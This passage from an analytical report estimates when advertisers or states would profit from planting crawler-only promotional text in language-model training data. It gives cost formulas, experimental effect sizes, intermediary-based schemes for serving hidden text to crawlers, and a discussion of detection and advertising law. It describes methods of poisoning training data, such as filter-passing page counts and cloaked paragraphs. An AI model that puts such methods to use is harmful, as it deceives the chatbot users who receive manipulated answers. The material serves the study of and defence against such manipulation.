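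| Crawler-only text for training | Cheap pages plus staff time | Months | Almost none | As long as people use the model | Blocklists, advertising law |

The only advantage of crawler-only text over paid placement is that it lasts longer. Dataset builders reuse old crawls, so a page that CCBot stored once could enter training sets for years and affect more than one model. GEO clients, by contrast, keep paying. Among lesser-known clients with at least 50 articles, the longest campaign typically ran for more than six months.

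### When planting text would pay

Planting text in training data is profitable for an advertiser if

P × N × T × Δ × c × m > K + F

The left side is the expected gain:

- P is the chance that the plan works at all, meaning that an AI company trains on enough of the text and the effect survives in the finished model.
- N is the number of relevant questions people ask that model each month.
- T is the number of months it stays in use.
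- Δ is the rise in the share of answers that favour the product.
- c is the share of those extra favourable answers that lead to a sale.
- m is the profit on each sale.

On the right side, K is the cost of publishing the text and F is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

The next table covers two cases. In the first, the mattress maker plants a claim about its little-known mattress. In the second, a famous mattress brand tries to make chatbots prefer it to an equally famous rival. Almost every input is an assumption, so the results are illustrations and not forecasts.

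| Input | Obscure claim | Famous brands |
|---|---|---|
| P | 25% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) |
| N | 500 (assumed) | 1 million (assumed) |
| T | 12 months (assumed) | 12 months (assumed) |
| Δ | 40 points (assumed) | 2.3 points (from a small model) |
| c | 1% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) |
| m | $200 (assumed) | $200 (assumed) |
| Expected gain | $1,200 | $138,000 |
| K | $2,080 (see below) | $1.25 million (see below) |
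| F | $0 (assumed) | $0 (assumed) |
| Result | Loss of $880 | Loss of $1.1 million |

Both cost estimates are based on the assumptions that an article costs $4, close to the Chinese price, that half of the pages pass the filters, and that each domain costs $10 and gets 65 pages crawled. The estimate for the obscure claim is also based on the assumption that it meets no more competing text than a backdoor does, so that 250 copies are enough. Getting 250 copies past the filters takes 500 pages on eight domains.

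Graf and colleagues measured the famous brand's 2.3 points in the largest model they trained, after instruction tuning, when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data. Matching that share in a training set of 15 trillion tokens would take 150 million planted tokens. Assuming 1,000 tokens per article, the finished data would need to contain 150,000 planted articles, which would require publishing 300,000 pages on about 4,600 domains.

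Machine-written pages would cost far less. A search consultant has published a 60,000-page website for $10. At that price, the famous brand would spend little beyond about $46,000 on domains, leaving an expected profit of $92,000. But thousands of new domains full of machine-written praise are easier to spot, so P would probably be lower. The 2.3-point effect is also close to the noise in the experiment. If the true effect on a commercial model were 0.2 points, the expected gain would fall to $12,000 and the campaign would lose money again. For the obscure claim, machine-written pages would reduce the cost to $80 plus staff time, but a week's work could easily use up the $1,200 gain.

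GEO has an advantage that the table leaves out. Suppose the mattress maker buys the cheapest three-month service for $520, and suppose it too has only a 25% chance of working. After three months the company asks the chatbots about its mattress. If the service has failed, it stops paying. If it has worked, it renews for the rest of the year and earns the same $4,800 that a successful training campaign would bring. The expected result is

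0.25 × ($4,800 − $2,080) − 0.75 × $520 = $290

A full year of GEO costs the same here as the training campaign and has the same chance of success. GEO makes a profit while the training campaign loses $880, because with GEO the mattress maker finds out early whether to continue. The profit is small, and it would disappear if the company itself faced more than about a 4% chance of a 50,000-yuan fine.

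### Whether a larger training set gives protection

The cost for a famous brand depends mainly on how the required amount of text grows with the training set. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment learned from about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was 520,000 tokens. If 520,000 tokens were enough for any model, the brand would need about 1,040 pages instead of 300,000, and a larger training set would give no protection. If the text has to remain 0.001% of the training set, the cost rises in proportion to the training set's size.

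Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered for backdoors. For preferences, Graf and colleagues did not test the question directly, but their results allow a rough check. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a large model with a low planted share saw about as many planted tokens as a small model with a share ten times higher:

| Planted tokens | Model size | Planted share | Effect before tuning | Effect after tuning |
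|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 points | +5.3 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |

If only the number of planted tokens mattered, the first two models should show similar effects, and so should the last two. If only their share of the training text mattered, the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models should show much weaker effects than the smaller models they are paired with. Before tuning, the results are closer to what we would expect if only the number mattered. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would help make up for the extra competing text.

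Neither pattern holds after tuning. The larger models kept less than half of the effect the smaller ones did, even with a similar number of planted tokens. Planting more tokens also made no clear difference to the biggest model, so a famous brand could pay for 150 million tokens and get no more influence than from 520,000, or no influence from either.

A training set of 15 trillion tokens is almost 300 times as large as the largest in this experiment, so extrapolating to that size is very uncertain. Planted claims compete mainly with other text on the same subject. A larger crawl therefore probably protects users better against claims planted by a famous brand, whose rivals gain more reviews, than against those planted by an unknown mattress maker.

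### Who might still find it worthwhile

A government doesn't need sales, so it can judge a campaign by the number of answers it changes. In the famous-brand example, the campaign would change an expected 69,000 answers at about $18 each, or 67 cents each with machine-written pages. A state might accept either price to spread its account of a war. It can also wait several years for results and keep publishing whether or not any one model picks up the text. But a state with its own media can publish its version openly, and Chinese state media have influenced language models without cloaking.

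Sellers targeting small languages need much less text. If a training set contained 10 billion tokens in a language, 0.001% of that would be only 100,000 tokens, or 100 articles. There would also be fewer customers, so this is most attractive for expensive products or political messages. In any language, the small brands that already buy GEO are the most likely buyers of planted text. An industry representative told *北京青年报* that these brands include newer companies that cannot afford advertising on large platforms, and makers of high-margin health products and cosmetics.

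Owners of large networks of established websites have already paid for their domains, and their sites have the links and crawl history that a new domain lacks. Adding a paragraph for crawlers would cost them almost nothing per page. But they risk more than a spammer with disposable domains, because a dataset builder who finds the paragraph on one site may exclude the whole network.

An intermediary could reach the same scale without owning any websites. Many sites rely on outside companies for hosting, security, advertising or page conversion, and some of these companies can already tell crawlers from people. Mobian produces *Time*'s crawler pages, and Poison Fountain's operator can change the text on every participating site at once. A commercial service could work the same way, selling advertisers a sentence or two across thousands of sites.

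Suppose such a service added 100 tokens to every page that a training crawler requested. At 65 pages per site, with a third of pages passing the filters, the totals per crawl would be:

| Participating sites | Planted tokens served | Planted tokens left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 million | 2.2 million |
| 10,000 | 65 million | 22 million |
| 100,000 | 650 million | 217 million |

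With 100,000 sites, a single advertiser could exceed the famous-brand example's 150 million tokens in one crawl. Dolma 3 removes long repeated passages, but added text this short would not be caught. This is probably the most realistic way to spread crawler-only text on a large scale, because every page would be genuine and on a site that crawlers already visit.

The service would be easy to expose, however. The same brand name would appear in the crawler's copy of 100,000 unrelated sites and in none of the browser copies, so comparing the two copies of one page on a few sites would reveal it. The intermediary would also have to either alter its customers' pages without permission or get their consent and rely on thousands of publishers to keep the plan secret.

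The intermediary could make money even if its clients did not. It could charge for each page served to a crawler without showing advertisers whether any model had changed. Chinese vendors already use GEO to sell GEO services. Since 2025, accounts in the network that Tang and colleagues studied have published 2,628 articles advertising these services.

### When rivals do the same

A planted preference also loses value once competitors copy it. Suppose the training data contains 100 statements in favour of each of two mattress brands. In the simple model in which answers reproduce the proportions in the data, each brand wins half of the comparisons:

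| Statements planted by the first brand | Statements planted by the second brand | First brand's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the last row, both companies have paid and are in the same position as before. Neither can safely stop, because the other would then gain. The head of one Chinese GEO company told the state broadcaster that businesses "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning, even as they themselves do it."

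Companies trying to influence training data would also have to guess what their rivals had planted, since neither side can see the other's crawler-only text. With retrieval, companies compete less directly when an answer lists several products, and a vendor can sometimes serve two competitors with the same article. In Tang and colleagues' pilot test, 53% of answers named at least one of the network's clients. But places on a list are limited, and a brand gains little from appearing there if all its competitors can buy a place too.

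### Advertising law

Chinese law already covers much of this trade. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a note from a network of advertising lawyers, cites laws on unfair competition and consumer rights, as well as the Advertising Law, which bans false claims and requires advertisers to identify advertisements as such.

*厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), by two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explains how these laws would apply. A company can lawfully publish true information, even repeatedly, to make AI models more likely to pick it up. Inventing rankings or expert reviews is unlawful, and the authorities don't necessarily have to prove that an AI system used the material or that anybody believed it. A client who orders the fabrication would usually bear the main responsibility, and a vendor who knowingly helps can also be liable.

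This matters for planted training data, whose effect may be impossible to prove. Under this reading, if the mattress maker invents a medical study and shows it only to crawlers, the company might not be protected just because the study is hard to trace to a chatbot's answer. The law is less clear about text that is selective but not false. To show that such text unlawfully interfered with an AI service, the authorities would need evidence beyond a single answer, such as repeated tests over time and records of what the company published.

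American and European law also restrict hidden advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and a federal rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake consumer reviews. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid editorial promotion that doesn't make the payment clear to consumers. These laws were written for promotion that consumers see, but crawler-only text reaches people only after a model has absorbed and reworded it, so it is uncertain how courts would treat it.

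A label like *Time*'s may not be enough either, because the chatbot's users may never see it. An unlabelled paragraph would be harder to defend, but a regulator would first have to obtain the version of the page served to the crawler.
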